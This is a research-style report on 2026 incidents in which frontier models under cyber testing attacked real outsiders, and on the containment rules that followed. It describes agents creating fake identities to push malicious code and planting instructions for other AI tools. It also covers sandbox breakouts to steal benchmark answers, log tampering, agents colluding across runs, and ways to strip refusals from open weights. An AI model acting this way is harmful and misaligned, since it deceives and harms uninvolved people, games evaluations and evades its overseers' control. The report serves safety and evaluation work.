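The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan and carry out an attack. Security testers originally built these tools for authorised work. The NCSC identified Artex as the most prominent of them. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise systems at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

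The NCSC found that the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little to run at scale. But it found no new capability in the tools they use, and the attacks were noisy and easy to detect. It warned that attacks could become harder to detect if developers of future frameworks put more effort into stealth. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

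The rise began around the time GLM-5.3's weights became public, but the NCSC did not connect it to that model. Blanco reports that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw as weakening the case for banning open models. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because the weights had been available for little more than a month and a criminal running a private copy leaves no record with the developer.

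Well-funded ransomware groups fall between lone hackers and states. On RAND's scale, they typically run OC3 operations, with budgets of up to $1 million. Such a group could pay an expert to work on a jailbreak for weeks, or buy dozens of exploits at the $1,000 each Firefox attack cost. It could also rent enough chips to run Kimi K3 privately and train away its refusals. Its members could recognise a false result and finish an attack that the model had only partly completed. The group would probably still lack the weights of the newest closed models and a state's collection of secret zero-days. Tests without safeguards therefore overstate the danger from these groups mainly because the groups have to wait a few months for open-weight models to catch up. A lone amateur may also be unable to use the model's full ability once it is available.

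## What did the 2026 testing incidents change?

The incidents led testers to restrict internet access and to watch hacking tests as they run. This makes the tests safer but less like a real attack. Until the summer of 2026, testers commonly switched off a model's classifiers and gave it open internet access to match what a capable attacker could do. In July, AISI discovered that models had used this access against people unconnected to the test. Models had also reached real companies from tests that should have been offline.

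### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. OpenAI (2026) describes the task as a capture-the-flag exercise in which the models had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI had turned on internet access so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

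On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed every run and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Claude Mythos 5 was the model in nine of those 10 runs.

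| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The malicious code was part of an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. The Mythos 5 agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent real people messages and files, some containing harmful code, and tried to plant instructions where other AI coding tools might read and follow them.

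These attempts failed. A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts nearly succeeded and that stopping them depended on people being vigilant.

The agents also affected one another. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Sol took two unsanctioned actions. In one, it used a GitHub access token, which another company's agent had left in public, to check whether a machine inside the range fetched updates from GitHub. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet and loaded it with attack code for a known flaw in the range's software, but the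 set-up did not work.

Because of this contact, the 10 runs were not independent lapses, so nine in 43 is only a rough guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

### Causes of the AISI incident

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task and kept looking for ways to do so when it proved difficult. AISI made this worse by misconfiguring the prompt in a number of runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. The misconfiguration cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still took unsanctioned actions.

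According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it did not say how the agents could use the internet. Alignment training teaches a model to act as its developer intends, and AISI had not thought models with that training needed to be told not to interfere with people outside the test.

AISI also had no monitoring designed to follow tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring detected the Tor traffic three days after the first unsanctioned behaviour. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

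AISI had given the models the connection, so they did not break out of its sandbox. AISI also does not describe them as helpful-only. It disabled the classifiers, which might have blocked some of the attacks, but this does not explain why the agents targeted outsiders.

AISI later replayed the incident in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar problems in other companies' models, but those in Mythos 5 were especially prominent. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model to stop when it reaches a real target, even if it can recognise one.

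### The Hugging Face and Irregular incidents

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which has 898 problems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models got internet access by breaching their sandbox and, on 11 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test problems and reached the production database that held them. Hugging Face shut the models out two days later and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

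Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had done it. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, all running with what OpenAI called "reduced cyber refusals" and without its production classifiers. The blogger Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that it runs the benchmark this way to estimate maximum cyber capability.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, working in separate sandboxes over a week. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days coordinating efforts to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

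The incident at Irregular, the company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, began with a misconfigured test environment that gave OpenAI's models internet access, although Irregular had told them they had none. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real internet domain. The model attacked the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, then found and used login credentials for the site. OpenAI says the attack involved a basic flaw, not a zero-day or a sophisticated sandbox escape.

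Claude models were involved in four similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to tests built by one evaluation partner, which had wrongly told the model it was offline. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

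| Incident | Safeguards reduced | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber classifiers off | AISI allowed it |
| Hugging Face | Refusals reduced and production classifiers off | The models broke out of their sandbox |
| Irregular | OpenAI describes a reduced-safeguard configuration | Irregular misconfigured the environment |
| Anthropic's evaluation partner | Cyber safeguards off | The partner's environment was misconfigured |

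All of these tests had reduced safeguards, but those did not open the connection in the AISI or Irregular incidents. A classifier might have blocked the attack on the website that Irregular's test reached by accident, but it would not have corrected the network error or made the model aware that the website was real.

### Would production safeguards have stopped the models?

Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but its announcement of the Critical finding for Astra gives few details. The conclusion is plausible, since those safeguards exist to block this kind of activity. It is reassuring about the public product but does not solve the testers' problem, because a hacking test with the same safeguards on would mostly measure the safeguards.

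OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, including impossible ones, to check whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. It instructed the models to develop exploits in a simulated version of the benchmark, with safeguards set to observe without intervening. Sol tried to attack the forbidden targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and still solved some tasks legitimately.

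This is good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to repeat one particular kind of misconduct, but weaker evidence about Astra's conduct in general. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the system card to clarify how the trap test related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

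AISI soon found that, in simulations with its cyber classifiers off, Astra took unsanctioned attack actions at a higher rate than Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the tests, which used Petri, a tool that simulates the whole scenario with language models so that nothing the tested model does can affect a real system. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

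The two results are compatible because a model can learn to avoid one kind of target and still attack another. OpenAI's trap consisted of security systems close to the task, while AISI's scenarios included outside software projects. Containment designed around the last incident could likewise fail to protect other kinds of targets, which is a good reason to restrict what a model can reach, whatever it has learned to avoid.

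### The new containment rules

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work, having completed what AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls the first phase of its security improvements. The NCSC supported the work. AISI had promised three changes before restarting its highest-risk tests, and said that it had now made them:

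- **Internet access.** AISI had planned network controls for its cyber ranges that would limit what a model could reach while preserving as much realism as possible. Staff now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default.
- **Live monitoring.** New monitoring follows each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **Test design.** AISI assumes that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and limits in advance how far it could get. It also planned extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that the model can solve it by the intended route.

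The last change should make the results more accurate and the testing safer, because testers learn nothing about a model's ability when it fails an impossible task.

The new monitoring also has an advantage over switching the cyber classifiers back on, which would block hacking in general, including the hacking that AISI wants to measure. A monitor that looks for actions outside the range can let the model attack everything inside it at full strength. AISI could therefore keep cyber safeguards disabled for its November tests on Zero Energy, as Thesis9 reports.

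Simulations like Petri avoid the danger to outsiders, but they cannot replace a cyber range. They can show whether a model would try to deceive a maintainer or plant malicious code. They are much less useful for measuring hacking skill, because a language model generates the results of the attack, and an exploit that succeeds in the simulation may not work on real software.

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups its plans for preventing another incident under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

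In August, OpenAI also announced a review of how it identifies higher-risk outside tests, agrees on their scope and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also set expectations for isolating the tests, handling credentials, monitoring models and deciding when to stop. This could give a developer more control over how independent testers examine its models. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve the value of independent testing, but testers are less independent if they need the developer's agreement to use realistic conditions.

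Governments have begun to set similar expectations for other testers. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance published by the Australian government in November 2026, covers cyber tests with safeguards reduced or disabled. It recommends limited permissions, login credentials that expire quickly and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage the risk.

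### The case for accepting less realistic tests

A real attacker has open internet access, so a model without it is a less faithful stand-in. The main argument for accepting this loss of realism is that people outside the test have not agreed to take part. AISI can authorise attacks on its own range, but not on a volunteer who maintains open-source software. In its October account of the incident, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

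In August, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, pointed out that monitoring alone would not be enough if it detected problems only afterwards (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Anthropic's January incident went undiscovered for months, and even AISI's quick response came after its agent had contacted real people.

Testers can also restrict internet access and keep much of its benefit. AISI originally allowed access so models could download tools. It could instead supply approved tools and reference material on the range, or permit downloads from selected sites while blocking messages, uploads and new accounts. The model would still have most of what it needs to study a system and write an exploit.

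The July incident suggests that some tests lose little from these restrictions. OpenAI says Sol's unsanctioned actions were unnecessary to complete the task, and neither helped. Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project also failed. If a model can solve a range from inside, closing the outside routes may barely affect its score.

Restricting a model's outside connections can make its success more convincing, because it has fewer places to find the answers. The models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the benchmark's answers, and a high score obtained that way would not have measured their ability to solve its problems. AISI reported in July that it had also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

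Successful attacks remain strong evidence under the new rules. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a completed task as a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model with restricted internet access takes over a network, an attacker using the same model with open access should be able to do so too.

### The case that results now understate attackers

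A model's failure in a test is now harder to interpret. The ceiling argument works only if an attacker's conditions are no better than the testers'. If testers block part of the internet, a failure shows only that the model could not succeed with the tools and connections it had. An attacker might succeed by using a service the testers blocked.

A real attacker would want a model to do several of the things that AISI classed as unsanctioned. Attackers create false identities, deceive employees, tamper with software their targets use and set up servers that a hacked machine can contact. A range that blocks all this can still measure how well a model exploits software, but it leaves out much of how people break into organisations. The July incident provided rare evidence about how models use these skills against real people, and testers cannot responsibly repeat it.

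Alignment training could widen the gap. Astra left the forbidden targets alone in OpenAI's trap test, as a developer should want. But a model trained to avoid doubtful shortcuts might also avoid unusual routes that its testers would have allowed. Someone with the weights could train that caution away, just as they could remove refusals.

Live monitoring creates a related scoring problem. If a monitor stops a run, testers do not know whether the model would have succeeded by a permitted route. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, but leaving it out may discard the attempts in which the model was most resourceful. Testers should report how many runs they stopped and why.

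The changes also make it harder to track progress over time. If a model tested in November does no better than one tested in June, it may be no more capable, or it may have lacked access that helped the earlier model. AISI could separate the two explanations by retesting older models under the new rules.

AISI had warned about a similar problem just before the incident. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's advice that readers always consider the computing budget behind an estimate of a model's cyber risk. The same reasoning applies to internet access, so a score should come with a description of which sites the model could reach and whether it could upload data, create accounts or contact anyone.

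No published study seems to have measured how much the new restrictions lower scores. Testers could estimate part of the effect safely by running the same range with no web access, then with an offline copy of useful websites, then with simulated outside services. If the score rose at each step, they would have reason to add a margin for what a real attacker could find online.

The case for containment is stronger, because strangers cannot protect themselves from a test they don't know about, and testers can describe and partly measure the lost realism. A contained test can still closely imitate an offline search for software flaws, but a failed test is much weaker evidence about phishing or supply-chain attacks, which depend on the people and services that testers now have to keep out of reach.
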